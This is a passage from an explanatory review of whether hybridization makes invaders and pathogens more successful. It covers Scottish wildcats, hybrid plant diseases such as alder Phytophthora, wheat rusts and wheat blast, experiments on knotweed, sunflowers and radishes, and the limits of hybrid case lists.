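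Todesco and colleagues cite evidence that brook charr hybridized more extensively in Canadian lakes that people had stocked more often. In Korea, a loach spread without stocking after people connected two river systems, and its genome replaced that of a native loach through a hybrid swarm. According to *Genomic replacement of native Cobitis lutheri with introduced C. tetralineata*, if neither species has a selective advantage, the speed of replacement depends on how many introduced fish arrive. The amount of pollen matters in the same way for plants, including San Francisco Bay's native cordgrass, which is threatened by hybrid pollen.

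If hybrid trout leave fewer offspring, stopping the supply of newcomers should let native genes recover, provided enough of them remain. This would help much less where hybrids are fitter, as hybrid salamander larvae seem to be.

### Wildcats that ran short of mates

Wildcats once lived across Britain, but habitat loss and persecution reduced them to scattered populations in northern Scotland. *New Perspectives on European Wildcat (Felis silvestris, Schreber 1777) Habitat Suitability* gives estimates of 30 to 430 mature animals. The estimates vary widely partly because wildcats are hard to tell from hybrids. *Epidemiology of a Hybrid Swarm* reports on 120 free-living cats caught in six priority areas for wildcat conservation between 2015 and 2019. It describes the population as a hybrid swarm of wildcats and domestic cats.

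European wildcats and domestic cats had lived near each other for a long time without merging. Two 2023 genome studies cited by Theodoropoulos and colleagues support this. Jamieson and colleagues found limited historical mixing between the two, and Howard-McCombe and colleagues concluded that the genetic swamping of the Scottish wildcat population was recent and that disease had accelerated it.

The mating rule from the duck model shows how a long separation can end abruptly. Suppose wildcats strongly prefer each other, so that γ is only 0.01. With one domestic cat for every wildcat, about 1 percent of a wildcat's matings are with domestic cats. This share rises to 9 percent with ten domestic cats per wildcat, and to half with a hundred. A collapse in wildcat numbers is therefore enough to cause rapid mixing, even if the cats' preferences and the fitness of their hybrids stay the same.

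Disease could have accelerated the mixing by killing wildcats, making mates even scarcer, or by favouring cats that had inherited resistance from domestic ancestors. In the second case, some domestic genes would have been useful, as the resistance gene was to the Brazilian earworms, but that would not mean the average hybrid was better suited to the wild than a wildcat.

No unmixed wildcats remain in Scotland, according to *How admixed captive breeding populations could be rescued using local ancestry information*. Cats in the captive breeding programme average 18 percent domestic ancestry, and those in the wild have more. But different cats carry different domestic segments, so between them they still have a nearly complete wildcat genome. By the study's calculations, breeders could come close to restoring the original wildcat genome by choosing pairs according to which segments each cat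 carries. Released cats would face the same shortage of wildcat mates as their ancestors and could hybridize again, unless many were released or few fertile domestic cats lived nearby.

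## Outbreak investigations: plant diseases of hybrid origin

Hybrid salamanders and trout live among relatives that biologists already know, but biologists often first notice a hybrid pathogen when it causes a new disease. Investigators then have to identify its parents from DNA. They have done this for diseases of alder, elm and several cereals, often with excellent evidence of hybrid ancestry. They have much less evidence that the hybrids outperform their parents, partly because they rarely see the hybrids that fail.

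### Why fungi and water moulds form hybrid lineages so easily

Fungi cause most of these diseases. Water moulds, which look like fungi but are only distantly related to them, cause the rest.

Species that live in the same area tend to evolve barriers to crossing, because individuals that produce poor hybrids leave fewer descendants, but species that have always lived apart have not been under this pressure. Mizeriene, Cerny and colleagues (2020), in *Patterns of Genetic Diversification in the Invasive Hybrid Plant Pathogen*, therefore consider crosses more likely between species from different regions, which the plant trade now brings together. Trade also mixes strains of a single species. According to *Global genomic analyses of wheat powdery mildew reveal association of pathogen spread*, trade took American mildew to Japan and European mildew to China, and both crossed with local strains.

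Animals can hybridize for the same reason, as the tiger salamanders in California did. But unlike most animals, many fungi and water moulds also multiply through asexual spores, which preserve a hybrid's combination of genes as clonal growth does in mother of millions. One successful hybrid can therefore start an epidemic even if it is sexually sterile.

Some fungi can apparently form hybrids without sex. Rust fungi spend most of their lives with two separate nuclei in each cell, each with one set of chromosomes. When the threads of two strains fuse, a nucleus may pass from one to the other. If one strain has nuclei A and B and the other has C and D, the exchange can produce a strain with A and C. Like an F1 plant, this strain has half its genome from each parent, but each half is an exact copy of a nucleus from an already successful strain.

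### A first-generation hybrid on alder

In the early 1990s, alders in Britain and then elsewhere in Europe began to lose their leaves, bleed from the bark and die. The cause was a water mould that biologists now call *Phytophthora* × *alni*. They first described it as one species with a common form and two rarer ones. Genetic work later showed that the common form was a hybrid of the other two, *P. uniformis* and *P.* × *multiformis*.

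The chromosome numbers are consistent with *P.* × *alni* being a cross between *P. uniformis* and *P.* × *multiformis*. *P. uniformis* has two sets of chromosomes, while *P.* × *multiformis* has four and is itself a hybrid of unknown origin. A sex cell with one set from *P. uniformis* and a sex cell with two sets from *P.* × *multiformis* would together give three sets, the number in *P.* × *alni*. An odd number of sets usually disrupts sexual reproduction, and researchers have found no sign of sexual recombination in *P.* × *alni*. It seems to be a first-generation cross that persists by cloning itself.

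Mizeriene and colleagues compared 158 samples of the hybrid from seven countries at ten variable stretches of DNA. A single genotype made up 55 percent of the samples, which suggests that one clone had spread across Europe. However, Aguayo and colleagues had earlier found that some members of this genotype have mitochondria from one parent species and some from the other. The two species must therefore have crossed more than once and produced almost the same hybrid each time. This is plausible because at least one parent, *P. uniformis*, varies so little. Mizeriene's team found only two genotypes among 85 samples of that species.

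*The Good, the Bad, and the Useable Microbes within the Common Alder* describes the hybrid as the most aggressive of the three. *An Overview of Phytophthora Species on Woody Plants in Sweden* reports tests in which the hybrid caused lesions on 89 percent of alder seedlings and 67 percent of birch seedlings, but those figures don't show how its parents would have done. The hybrid may not have the advantage everywhere, because *P. uniformis* tolerates frost better and is more common in northern Europe than further south.

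### Wheat rusts that exchange nuclei

In 1998 a new strain of wheat stem rust, Ug99, appeared in Uganda. It could infect more than 80 percent of the wheat lines from the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, whose varieties farmers grow in many countries. In *Emergence of the Ug99 lineage of the wheat stem rust pathogen* (2019), Li, Upadhyaya and colleagues separately sequenced the two nuclei of Ug99 and those of an Australian strain from 1954. The Australian strain belongs to an older lineage, race 21, which has been common in southern Africa since at least the 1920s.

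One nucleus was nearly identical in Ug99 and race 21, differing at about 9,000 DNA letters, compared with 876,000 to 1.4 million for other pairs of nuclei. If race 21 had been a parent in an ordinary sexual cross, its two nuclei would first have fused and swapped pieces of chromosome, and Ug99 would have inherited a patchwork of both. Li and colleagues found no such swaps in Ug99, whereas in flax rust, a related fungus, each new set of chromosomes has an average of 115.

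They also checked that the shared chromosomes came from a single nucleus by treating intact spores of the older strain with a chemical that links stretches of DNA lying close together. About 85 percent of each shared chromosome's links to other chromosomes were to others in the shared set, as expected if the whole set sits in one nucleus.

McTaggart, James and colleagues (2022), in *Sexual reproduction is the null hypothesis for life cycles of rust fungi*, objected that this evidence does not rule out normal sex. Stem rust reproduces sexually on barberry, where it has a stage with only one kind of nucleus. Several partners can fertilise the same individual at that stage, and all the offspring then inherit its nucleus unchanged. Race 21 and Ug99 could be half-siblings produced this way.

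If so, the Ug99 lineage would be about as old as race 21 and would have gone unnoticed for some 70 years. Li's family tree also places Ug99's copy of the shared nucleus within the race 21 group, which suggests it branched off later. An exchange of nuclei therefore seems more likely, but nobody has identified the other parent. An Iranian strain has a nucleus similar to Ug99's second one, though the strain may have acquired it from Ug99.

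Wheat yellow rust now provides a stronger case, because investigators have identified both parents. *Long‐term surveillance reveals hybridization by nuclear reassortment and intercontinental spread* (Hovmøller, Thach and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3,240 samples from 41 countries. A lineage called PstS10 appeared in northern Europe in 2012. One of its nuclei is 99.98 percent identical to a nucleus in an older European lineage, and the other matches a nucleus in a second lineage equally well. Both lineages were common on wheat there at the time. The half-sibling explanation would have to apply to both nuclei, which is much less likely.

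PstS10 was the most common yellow rust lineage in Europe from 2014, and it caused severe epidemics after reaching Australia in 2017. This suggests it was fitter than its parents on the wheat varieties farmers were growing, though a survey can't separate the effect of the new combination of nuclei from those of later mutations or changes in varieties. *Nuclear exchange generates population diversity in the wheat leaf rust pathogen* found exchanges of whole nuclei in a third wheat rust.

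Hybridization created the Ug99 lineage but probably not its most damaging trait, the ability to attack wheat with the resistance gene *Sr31*. In Li and colleagues' reconstruction, the ancestor of Ug99 first acquired its two nuclei and later gained this ability.

### Dutch elm disease: genes from the species it replaced

Two fungi have caused epidemics of Dutch elm disease. *Ophiostoma ulmi* began spreading in western Europe around 1910. The more aggressive *O. novo-ulmi* followed in the mid-twentieth century and killed most mature elms in Europe and North America, according to *Enhanced Outcrossing, Directional Selection and Transgressive Segregation Drive Evolution of Novel Phenotypes*. *O. novo-ulmi* also replaced *O. ulmi*, which *Complexities underlying the breeding and deployment of Dutch elm disease resistant elms* describes as nearly extinct on both continents.

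As *O. novo-ulmi* replaced the older species, *O. ulmi*, it acquired some of that species' genes. Investigators identified them as stretches of *O. ulmi* DNA in otherwise *O. novo-ulmi* genomes. Some of these genes determine which of two mating types a strain has, and a strain can mate only with the opposite type. Much of the invading population had a single type, and it acquired the other from *O. ulmi*. It also acquired genes that stop the threads of different strains from fusing. Viruses pass between strains through fused threads and can spread easily through a uniform clone, so these genes probably protected the fungus from them.

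A post on the genome research, *How invasive pathogens benefit from their cousins*, claims that hybridization between the older and newer fungi creates more successful and virulent strains. The evidence for greater virulence is weaker. Strains with DNA from another lineage grew faster at high temperatures, as expected if the DNA came from *O. ulmi*, which grows faster at 30 °C than *O. novo-ulmi*. In a laboratory test of virulence, these strains caused dead patches of a different size, but that doesn't show that they cause worse disease in elms. *O. novo-ulmi* was already more aggressive than *O. ulmi* before it acquired these genes, so those genes can't have started its epidemic.

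The two subspecies of *O. novo-ulmi* also crossed when their ranges met in Europe in the 1970s. *Enhanced Outcrossing, Directional Selection and Transgressive Segregation Drive Evolution of Novel Phenotypes* reports that by 1983–1986 about 75 percent of the fungus at two sites, Limburg in the Netherlands and Orvieto in Italy, consisted of hybrids with high growth and virulence. These hybrids resembled the subspecies *americana* in both traits and did not yet surpass both parents. One mating type, absent or rare around 1980, reached about 43 percent at Limburg and 32 percent at Orvieto by 2008. This made sexual reproduction much easier and produced more new genetic combinations for selection to act on.

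### New diseases on triticale and wheat

Plant breeders made triticale by crossing wheat with rye, and the crop resisted powdery mildew until 2001. Researchers at the University of Zurich and elsewhere later compared 46 mildew genomes from several hosts and found that the mildew on triticale was a hybrid of the forms that attack wheat and rye. They also concluded that mildew had overcome the resistance of bread wheat in the same way about 10,000 years ago.

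*Phylogeography and virulence structure of the powdery mildew population* reports tests of 72 mildew samples, most from wheat and triticale, on varieties of all three crops:

| Source of mildew | On triticale | On wheat | On rye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triticale (35 samples) | all infected it | all infected it, but less aggressively than wheat mildew | none infected it |
| Wheat (35 samples) | 5 infected it | all infected it | none infected it |
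| Rye (2 samples) | infected 2 of 15 varieties | neither infected it | both infected it |

The hybrid has a clear advantage on triticale, but it is weaker than wheat mildew on wheat and can't infect rye. Its success depends on farmers growing a crop on which its parents do poorly. *Expecting the unexpected* likewise points out that a hybrid pathogen with a new host no longer has to compete directly with its parents.

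Wheat blast has a more complicated ancestry. The disease appeared in Brazil in 1985 and caused outbreaks in Bangladesh in 2016 and Zambia in 2018, according to *The ACE1 secondary metabolite gene cluster is a pathogenicity factor*. It is caused by *Pyricularia oryzae*, a fungus best known for infecting rice, and most lineages of the fungus specialise on one kind of grass. Rahnama, Condon and colleagues (2023), in *Recent co-evolution of two pandemic plant diseases in a multi-hybrid swarm*, compared a wheat blast genome with those of 96 strains from other hosts. They found that it was a patchwork of long segments from several of these specialised lineages, including one that nobody has sampled. Depending on the chromosome, 78 to 96 percent of the stretches they compared were identical to the matching stretch in a strain from another host.

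The researchers used old samples to work out the order of the crosses. A strain from 1980 had ancestry from only two populations, which live on the grasses *Eleusine* and *Urochloa*. Strains collected from wheat in 1985 and 1986 also had ancestry from the unsampled population. They dated the first cross to about 1968, with a plausible range of 1952 to 1975, by counting mutations in segments that all the strains had inherited from the same founder. Most of the later mixing seems to have happened between 1978 and 1980, only a few years before the first outbreak.

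Wheat can detect certain fungal proteins and block the infection. Fungal populations on other grasses already had missing or defective versions of the genes for two of these proteins, and the crosses combined these versions in single strains. Most of the mutations behind the disease were therefore older than the disease itself. Two other defective versions of one gene arose by new mutation, so the fungus could also lose that protein without crossing.

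Rahnama and colleagues suggest that the strains mated in hay, where dead or dying grasses could no longer defend themselves. This is speculative, since nobody has seen the fungus mate in nature. They also think the hybrids may cause more severe disease than their parents, but did not test this. The hybrids obviously do better on wheat than parents that rarely infect it, but nobody knows how well they do on the parents' usual host grasses.

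### The hybrids that nobody sequences

Plant pathologists usually sequence a fungus or water mould because it is causing damage, so hybrids that die out or cause mild disease are much less likely to be recorded. The same bias affects lists of hybrid plants and animals. *Hybridization Facilitates Adaptive Evolution in Two Major Fungal Pathogens* notes that most hybrids between species adapted to different habitats should be less fit than either parent in the parents' habitats. *Fungal Pathogen Emergence* describes most natural hybrids as transient. It also examines laboratory hybrids of two maize fungi, which were less virulent than their parents.

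Outbreak investigations can show what share of outbreak strains are hybrids, but not what share of all new strains are hybrids. Both numbers are needed to tell whether hybrids are more likely than other strains to cause an outbreak. Suppose 10 of 50 new outbreak strains are hybrids. If hybrids also make up 20 percent of all new strains, including the harmless ones, they are no more likely than other strains to cause an outbreak. If they make up only 2 percent, they are about 12 times as likely.

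Goss, Cardenas and colleagues (2011) point out in *The Plant Pathogen Phytophthora andina Emerged via Hybridization* that hybrids were also hard to recognise before sequencing became cheap. Researchers have since found some without an outbreak to alert them. *Evidence of a Natural Hybrid Oomycete Isolated from Ornamental Nursery Stock* (Benavent-Celma, McLaggan and colleagues, 2023) describes a hybrid water mould found in a general survey of ornamental plants. Li and colleagues compared Ug99 with strains from around the world and found signs of nuclear exchange in strains from Pakistan and the Czech Republic too.

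Recent surveys are broader, but disease still influences the choice of sites in many of them. In *Oomycete Diversity and Ecology in Declining Alder Stands in Switzerland*, Mizeriene, Lygis and Prospero (2025) sampled soil and water as well as bark, though in stands already declining. In Hovmøller and colleagues' yellow rust survey, the number of samples from each place partly reflected how common epidemics were there. They detected ten spreads between continents, three of which had little effect on disease, and they warn that researchers may overlook such cases.

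What researchers sample also affects which lineages they find. *Phytophthora, Nothophytophthora and Halophytophthora diversity in rivers, streams and riparian alder ecosystems* reports on 57 alder forest sites in Austria. Bark lesions yielded *P.* × *alni* from seven trees, *P. uniformis* from five and *P.* × *multiformis* from two. Of these three, only *P. uniformis* was found in the soil around the roots. Some water moulds are harder to recover from soil than others, so the two hybrids may have been present there but undetected. To estimate how often hybrids become dangerous, researchers would need to sample both healthy and diseased plants, identify harmless hybrids as well as harmful ones, and test the hybrids and their parents on the same hosts.

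## Controlled experiments: Bohemian knotweed and other hybrids

For a few invaders, researchers have compared hybrids with their parents in common garden experiments. A reliable result requires many individuals of each kind, because plants of the same ancestry can differ greatly.

The source of the hybrids also matters, because wild hybrids have already survived selection. Growing them in a garden can show that successful hybrids are vigorous, but not that crossing usually produces vigorous plants. To test whether it does, researchers have to cross the parent species to make new, "resynthesised" hybrids and follow their descendants before selection removes the weaker ones. The main knotweed experiment used wild hybrids, while the sunflower and radish experiments used resynthesised ones.

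### Bohemian knotweed

Japanese knotweed (*Fallopia japonica*) and giant knotweed (*F. sachalinensis*) are perennials from eastern Asia that spread by underground stems, or rhizomes. People brought both to Europe in the nineteenth century, and later to North America, as garden and fodder plants. They were popular before they escaped onto waste ground and river banks, where they grow fast and eventually displace most native plants.

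About 50 years after the introductions, botanists recorded a hybrid, Bohemian knotweed (*F.* × *bohemica*). It has 66 chromosomes, half of Japanese knotweed's 88 plus half of giant knotweed's 44. All the Japanese knotweed in Europe appears to be a single female clone, so it has no males of its own species to supply pollen. The hybrids can set viable seed and can also pollinate that clone. The invasion had depended on pieces of rhizome to spread, but crossing made sexual reproduction possible, and many different hybrid genotypes now grow in Europe and North America.

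Parepa, Fischer and colleagues (2014), in *Hybridization increases invasive knotweed success*, tested whether the hybrid also grows better. They used 27 clones of the hybrid, 13 of Japanese knotweed and 10 of giant knotweed, collected between southern Switzerland and northern Germany. The clones had grown in one botanical garden for several years, which should have removed most lingering effects of their original sites.

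In August 2010, the researchers planted one seedling each of five native species (herb Robert, wood avens, red campion, comfrey and stinging nettle) in each of 500 four-litre pots. Ten days later they buried a short piece of knotweed rhizome in the middle of each pot, using ten pots per clone. This imitates a common way for knotweed to invade, when a flood or a gardener leaves a fragment among young plants. The pots stood outdoors near Bern for a year, and then the researchers cut, dried and weighed everything above ground.

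About two-thirds of the rhizomes sprouted, at similar rates in all three knotweeds, but the surviving hybrids weighed about three times as much on average as the parents. The statistical test compared the hybrid with both parents together, but the parents grew almost equally well, so the hybrid clearly outgrew the better parent too.

The native plants weighed 20 percent less in pots with living knotweed than in pots where it had failed. This difference is hard to interpret because nobody chose which pots would have no knotweed, and it may have failed in some of them because the natives were doing especially well. Comparing only the pots with living knotweed is more informative, and in those the hybrid reduced native growth more than its parents did.

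Earlier experiments had suggested that knotweed releases chemicals that harm neighbouring plants. To test whether such chemicals explained the hybrid's advantage, Parepa and colleagues mixed activated carbon, which binds many organic compounds, into the soil of half the pots. If knotweed were poisoning the natives, carbon should have helped them. Instead, the natives weighed 15 percent less with carbon, and more knotweed rhizomes sprouted. Sprouting increased most in giant knotweed, by more than half.

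This suggests the natives were inhibiting the knotweed, rather than the reverse. Activated carbon can also affect plant growth and soil organisms directly, so the evidence isn't conclusive. Carbon didn't significantly change the knotweed's weight once it had sprouted, so this result doesn't support the idea that the hybrid grew larger by releasing chemicals that suppress other plants. The researchers think such chemicals might still matter later in an invasion.

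Hybrid clones differed a great deal in sprouting, growth and effect on native species, so the results of an experiment with only one or two of them would have depended heavily on which clones were chosen. The hybrid's genetic variety may account for less of this variation than it seems to, because the Japanese knotweed clones, which are genetically identical, also differed significantly in sprouting and growth. On the logarithmic scale of the analysis, their growth varied nearly as much as that of the hybrids. Inherited chemical marks on the DNA are one possible cause of the differences among the identical clones, as with English cordgrass, but nobody has shown that they produced them.

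Two explanations for the hybrid's average advantage remain open. One is heterosis, which clonal growth would preserve. The other is that some hybrids may have inherited their vigour from a parent that the experiment did not include. In surveys of genetic markers, European hybrids are mostly intermediate between the parents but also have some distinctive genetic material, which Parepa and colleagues suggest may come from parental plants that never reached Europe.

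The experiment also lasted only a year and used small pots of fertile soil, whereas wild knotweed builds up rhizome networks over many years. It did not test knotweed growing from seed or invading taller, established vegetation. Its results are consistent with field observations from the Czech Republic, where the hybrid was spreading faster than either parent, according to a 2004 study by Mandák, Pyšek and Bímová that Parepa and colleagues cite. But a newer invader may spread faster partly because it has more empty habitat left to fill. There is good evidence that Bohemian knotweed is the stronger competitor, at least for young plants on fertile ground. It is less clear how much of its spread in the field comes from that strength, because the hybrid also has fertile seed and may have had different opportunities to spread.

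### Sunflowers over eight generations

Annual sunflowers suit a longer experiment because each generation takes only a year. The common sunflower, *Helianthus annuus*, grows across most of the United States, and a distinctive form, *texanus*, lives in central and southern Texas alongside a smaller species, *H. debilis*. Botanists long believed that the common sunflower had spread into Texas by picking up useful genes from *H. debilis*. Earlier experiments by Kenneth Whitney and colleagues supported this idea with evidence that *H. debilis* traits for resisting insects and tolerating the physical environment could be beneficial. The conference abstract *Replaying the clock in hybrid evolution* describes a later plan to make new hybrids, leave them to natural selection and see whether they came to resemble *texanus*.

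Mitchell, Owens and colleagues (2019) reported the results in *Hybridization speeds adaptive evolution in an eight-year field experiment*. The team crossed *H. debilis* with a common sunflower from Oklahoma, then crossed the offspring with another common sunflower from northern Texas. About three-quarters of the resulting plants' genes came from the common sunflower. In 2003 the researchers planted 500 of these hybrids at a wildflower centre in central Texas, and 500 pure common sunflowers as a control in a separate plot 260 metres away. They planted a second hybrid population at a field station 14.5 kilometres away, where there was no room for a control.

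The populations then reproduced on their own. The researchers tilled the plots each winter, since these sunflowers need disturbed soil, and pulled up wild sunflowers within 250 metres. They stored seed from every generation. In 2017 they grew several generations together at the wildflower centre and measured fitness as the number of viable seeds per plant.

In the first generation, the hybrids produced fewer seeds than the controls, though the evidence was only moderate. Generations two to four were missing from the garden because too few stored seeds germinated. In generations five to seven, hybrids and controls produced about the same number of seeds. By the eighth, hybrids from the wildflower centre produced 51 or 56 percent more seeds than the controls (the paper gives both figures), and the statistical range only just excluded no difference. Hybrids from the field station produced 14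 percent more, which was not significant. They may have been at a disadvantage because they had evolved at a different site from the test garden.

The evidence that the hybrids improved over time is stronger than the evidence that they finished ahead of the controls. Mitchell, Luu and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid evolution repeats itself across environmental contexts in Texas sunflowers (Helianthus)*, added another pair of hybrid and control populations near the coast at Houston. Hurricane Harvey destroyed most of their first test garden there in 2017, and they replanted it in 2019. The table shows the average change in seed production per generation, in standard deviations.

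| Population | Change per generation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Wildflower centre, hybrid | +0.154 | 0.096 to 0.211 |
| Wildflower centre, control | +0.001 | −0.047 to 0.047 |
| Field station, hybrid | +0.115 | 0.052 to 0.180 |
| Houston, hybrid | +0.041 | 0.003 to 0.079 |
| Houston, control | −0.025 | −0.062 to 0.011 |

All three hybrid populations improved and neither control did. Across 24 traits, the changes at the wildflower centre and Houston were strongly correlated in hybrids (0.81) but only very weakly in controls (0.08). Random drift would be unlikely to produce such similar changes at two sites. Some of the hybrids' changes also make sense as adaptations. For example, midges killed a smaller share of their seeds.

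Part of the hybrids' rapid progress, however, made up for a worse start. At first, their traits as a whole were further from those of the local *texanus* than the controls' were. At the wildflower centre, that distance fell from 3.14 to 1.71 in the hybrids and from 2.46 to 1.66 in the controls, on the same scale. The hybrids evolved faster but ended up about as close to the local form as the controls did. They surpassed the controls only in seed production.

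Despite the weeding, pollen from wild sunflowers reached the plots, and from about the sixth generation roughly 5 percent of the genetic variants in the hybrids came from outside the experiment. The team could not measure this in the controls. Sunflowers reject pollen that matches their own at certain genes, and the hybrids descended from so few parents that they probably often rejected one another's pollen, which would have given local pollen an advantage. Local pollen may also have produced healthier offspring by replacing gene combinations that worked badly. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from *texanus* genes rather than from the original cross with *H. debilis*. Mitchell and colleagues argue that newly formed hybrid populations in nature would absorb local genes in the same way, which seems reasonable.

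The researchers also did not use the other parent, *H. debilis*, as a control, because it already lives in the area and is presumably well adapted to it. They wanted to know whether crossing helps a newcomer adapt, so the common sunflower is the right comparison. But the experiment can't show that the hybrids would outperform both parents in Texas.

The experiment was meant to repeat the origin of *texanus* as a natural hybrid. The 2022 paper also reports, however, that newer genetic data do not support a hybrid origin, and *texanus* may instead have evolved from variation already present in the common sunflower. The experiment still shows that hybridization can speed up adaptation, but not that it did so when sunflowers first spread into Texas.

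### Radishes in Michigan, California and Texas

California's invasive radish descends from the cultivated radish and wild radish (*Raphanus raphanistrum*), a widespread weed. For *Weed evolution after crop gene introgression*, Campbell, Snow and Ridley (2006) set up four populations of new hybrids and four of pure wild radish in Michigan. Over four generations, the hybrid and wild populations grew at similar rates, and the hybrids' pollen became more fertile.

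The researchers then grew the hybrids and wild radish in Michigan and California. In Michigan, the hybrids produced slightly fewer seeds over their lifetimes than wild radish. In California, they produced about 270 percent more seeds, and their survival rate was about 22 percent higher. Anyone who tested them only in Michigan would have concluded that the cross was harmless. The result fits the history of California, where hybrids replaced their parents.

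In *Hybridization Alters Early Life-History Traits and Increases Plant Colonization Success in a Novel Region*, Hovick, Campbell and colleagues (2012) found that hybrids also colonised a site in Texas better than wild radish did. Mitchell and colleagues note that hybrids from one radish cross can do well in different environments by developing different traits in each. This would help an invader that reaches many kinds of habitat. But the radish results may not apply to crosses between two wild species, because farmland is more uniform than most wild habitats and favours different genes.

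### Hybrids without a clear advantage

Variable-leaf watermilfoil, the water plant with two introduced pure lineages and a hybrid, shows how much the choice of parent matters. *Hybridization, cryptic diversity, and invasiveness in introduced variable-leaf watermilfoil* is a survey of 20 lakes in the northeastern United States rather than a garden experiment. One pure lineage comes from the Atlantic coastal plain and the other, called Continental, from elsewhere in North America. The researchers measured each of the three lineages in seven lakes, with one lake containing both the hybrid and the Atlantic lineage.

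| Trait | Hybrid compared with Continental | Hybrid compared with Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| Plant matter per cubic metre of water | 1.8 times as much | no significant difference |
| Weight of each plant | 2.9 times as much | no significant difference |
| Plants per square metre | fewer | no significant difference |
| Branches per gram | no significant difference | 1.3 times as many |
| Share of shallow water occupied | no significant difference | no significant difference |

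The hybrid was about as heavy as the Atlantic lineage and branched about as much as the Continental one. This combination could help a plant that spreads by fragments, since each branch tip may break off and take root. But the hybrid did not occupy significantly more of the lakes' shallow water, and the Continental lineage, which had the smallest plants, was the most widespread in New England.

Conditions varied from lake to lake, and the team could adjust only for those it measured. The survey also did not include the hybrid's other parent species, *Myriophyllum laxum*. The study therefore helps lake managers see which plants cause the most trouble, but it can't show what effect hybridization itself had.

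The bur-marigold *Bidens* × *decipiens* is a more negative case. The botanist Carl Warnstorf described and named it in 1895, according to *Molecular Evidence for the Status of Bidens connata Muhl. ex Willd*, by Galkina, Razumova and colleagues. Its parents are the native *B. cernua* and the American invader *B. frondosa*. *Hybridization of alien and aboriginal taxons of Bidens L. genus*, by Galkina and Vinogradova, reports that it arose independently in European Russia from crosses between these species. Kew's online plant database, POWO, lists it from Britain to Ukraine and central Russia in its entry *Bidens × decipiens Warnst*.

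The hybrid is therefore widespread, yet *Plant Invasion Research in Russia* describes it as less competitive than *B. frondosa*. A weak hybrid can stay widespread if its parents keep producing it, so a hybrid's range is poor evidence of its vigour. The same review describes two goldenrod hybrids as scattered and weaker than their parents, though one is beginning to establish itself. It concludes that superior hybrids are the exception. That may well be right, but the review gives no measurements of competitiveness for these plants, and they all belong to the daisy family. It also reports that the most troublesome hybrids among European evening primroses usually had troublesome parents, which suggests that a hybrid may simply inherit its invasiveness.

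Western corn rootworm allows a test of mixing within a single species. Beetles from the United States founded separate outbreaks in northwestern Italy and in central and southeastern Europe, which met in northern Italy in 2008. Researchers collected 600 adults from three maize fields there in 2012 for *No Clear Effect of Admixture between Two European Invading Outbreaks*. Genetic markers showed that about 62 percent had mixed ancestry. The team also identified each female's mate from the sperm she had stored, so it could compare these mates with all the males in the field.

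Mixed ancestry had no detectable effect on a beetle's chance of mating or choice of mate. The researchers then kept the beetles without food or water until they died. Mixed females had a risk of death about 20 percent lower than unmixed ones, a borderline significant result, while mixed males did no better and possibly worse. The difference between the sexes was clear in only one of the three fields. It probably matters little in nature, because adult beetles in maize-growing areas rarely starve before reproducing.

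The beetles had already survived to adulthood, so the study could not detect an effect on eggs or larvae. It mentions unpublished laboratory tests that covered those stages in first-generation crosses, where the values fell between those of the two parents or equaled one of them. Timing may also explain the result, because both outbreaks had been spreading for at least a decade before the 2012 sampling. Each may already have overcome the problems of a small founding population that mixing could have solved.

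### The fair comparison

The results of these studies depended on which parent the researchers used, where they grew the plants and how long they waited. A fair test of whether hybridization made a better invader should therefore run for several generations in the invaded habitat and compare the hybrid with the parent that does better there, which may not be the one that does best at home. For a plant that spreads mainly by cloning, such as knotweed, several years of growth may matter more than several generations of seed.

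None of these experiments meets all three conditions. The knotweed experiment included both parents but lasted one year in pots. The sunflower and radish experiments ran for several generations in the field but compared the hybrids with only one parent species. Long field experiments are also hard to repeat. The sunflower team had to stop after eight generations because land use changed, and Mitchell and colleagues expect replication to come mostly from studies of other species.

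## Comparisons across many species

An experiment can show that one hybrid outgrows its parents in a particular garden, but not whether hybrids in general are more likely than other lineages to become invasive. Biologists have studied the general question by collecting cases, comparing plant families and pooling experimental results. Their answers differ, partly because these methods measure different things.

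### The case lists

In their 2000 paper, Ellstrand and Schierenbeck sought at least 25 well-documented examples of invasive plant hybrids and did not attempt a full count. They required evidence of a cross and some sign of invasiveness. The cross also had to be spontaneous, which excluded many hybrids that had escaped from cultivation, including certain mints and poplars. Finally, the hybrid had to be an established, stable lineage, not a short-lived local mixture.

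The 28 plants that qualified came from 12 families. Twenty-four were herbs, 19 were perennials, and about half could spread clonally. Eighteen had at least one non-native parent. The test of invasiveness was loose enough to include very different kinds of plants. Bohemian knotweed is a noxious weed, whereas a hybrid violet qualified because it had colonised polluted pine forests in central Germany.

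Hybrids between sugar beet and wild beets have given rise to weedy lineages in beet fields. Sugar beet normally flowers in its second year, after farmers have harvested the root, while wild beets flower in their first. Seed companies grow some of their sugar beet seed near the Mediterranean, where pollen from wild beets reaches the crop. When farmers in northern Europe sow this seed, some of the plants are hybrids that flower early and leave a woody root that farmers can't sell and that damages machinery. The weedy lineages grow where the crop grows but set seed before the harvest, a combination that neither parent has.

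All 28 cases came from temperate regions, and all but two from the northern hemisphere's temperate and Arctic zones. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck suspected this had more to do with where evolutionary biologists work than with biology. All 28 also grew on disturbed ground in at least part of their range, but the pair warned that this pattern might be misleading too, because botanists visit such places more often.

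The two researchers updated the list in 2009. They dropped a few cases that had proved mistaken or were supported only by an abstract or a personal communication, but they added more than they removed. In *Hybridisation is associated with increased fecundity and size in invasive taxa*, Hovick and Whitney (2014) counted 35 cases in the 2009 list and found 72 in their own wider search of plants, animals and fungi. They left out one earlier entry, the "strawhull" form of weedy rice, because of newer genetic evidence against a hybrid origin. They kept the Texas sunflower, although later data have cast doubt on its hybrid origin too.

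### Why a list cannot give a rate

These lists include only plants that are both hybrids and invaders, so the number of cases doesn't show how often hybrids invade. The table describes three invented regions, each with 2,000 plant lineages and 28 hybrid invaders.

| Region | Invasive hybrids | Other hybrids | Invasive non-hybrids | Other non-hybrids | Share of hybrids that invade | Share of non-hybrids that invade |
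|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 252 | 172 | 1,548 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 28 | 252 | 34 | 1,686 | 10% | 2% |
| C | 28 | 1,372 | 60 | 540 | 2% | 10% |

A botanist who collected hybrid invaders would find 28 cases in each region. But hybrids are as likely as non-hybrids to invade in region A, five times as likely in B, and one-fifth as likely in C. The share of invaders that are hybrids can also mislead. In region C it is nearly a third (28 of 88) only because hybrids are so common there.

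The bur-marigold *Bidens* × *decipiens* is a hybrid that competes less well than its invasive parent. *Plant Invasion Research in Russia* also reports that *Conyza bonariensis*, an invasive fleabane, hybridizes rarely or not at all in southern Europe.

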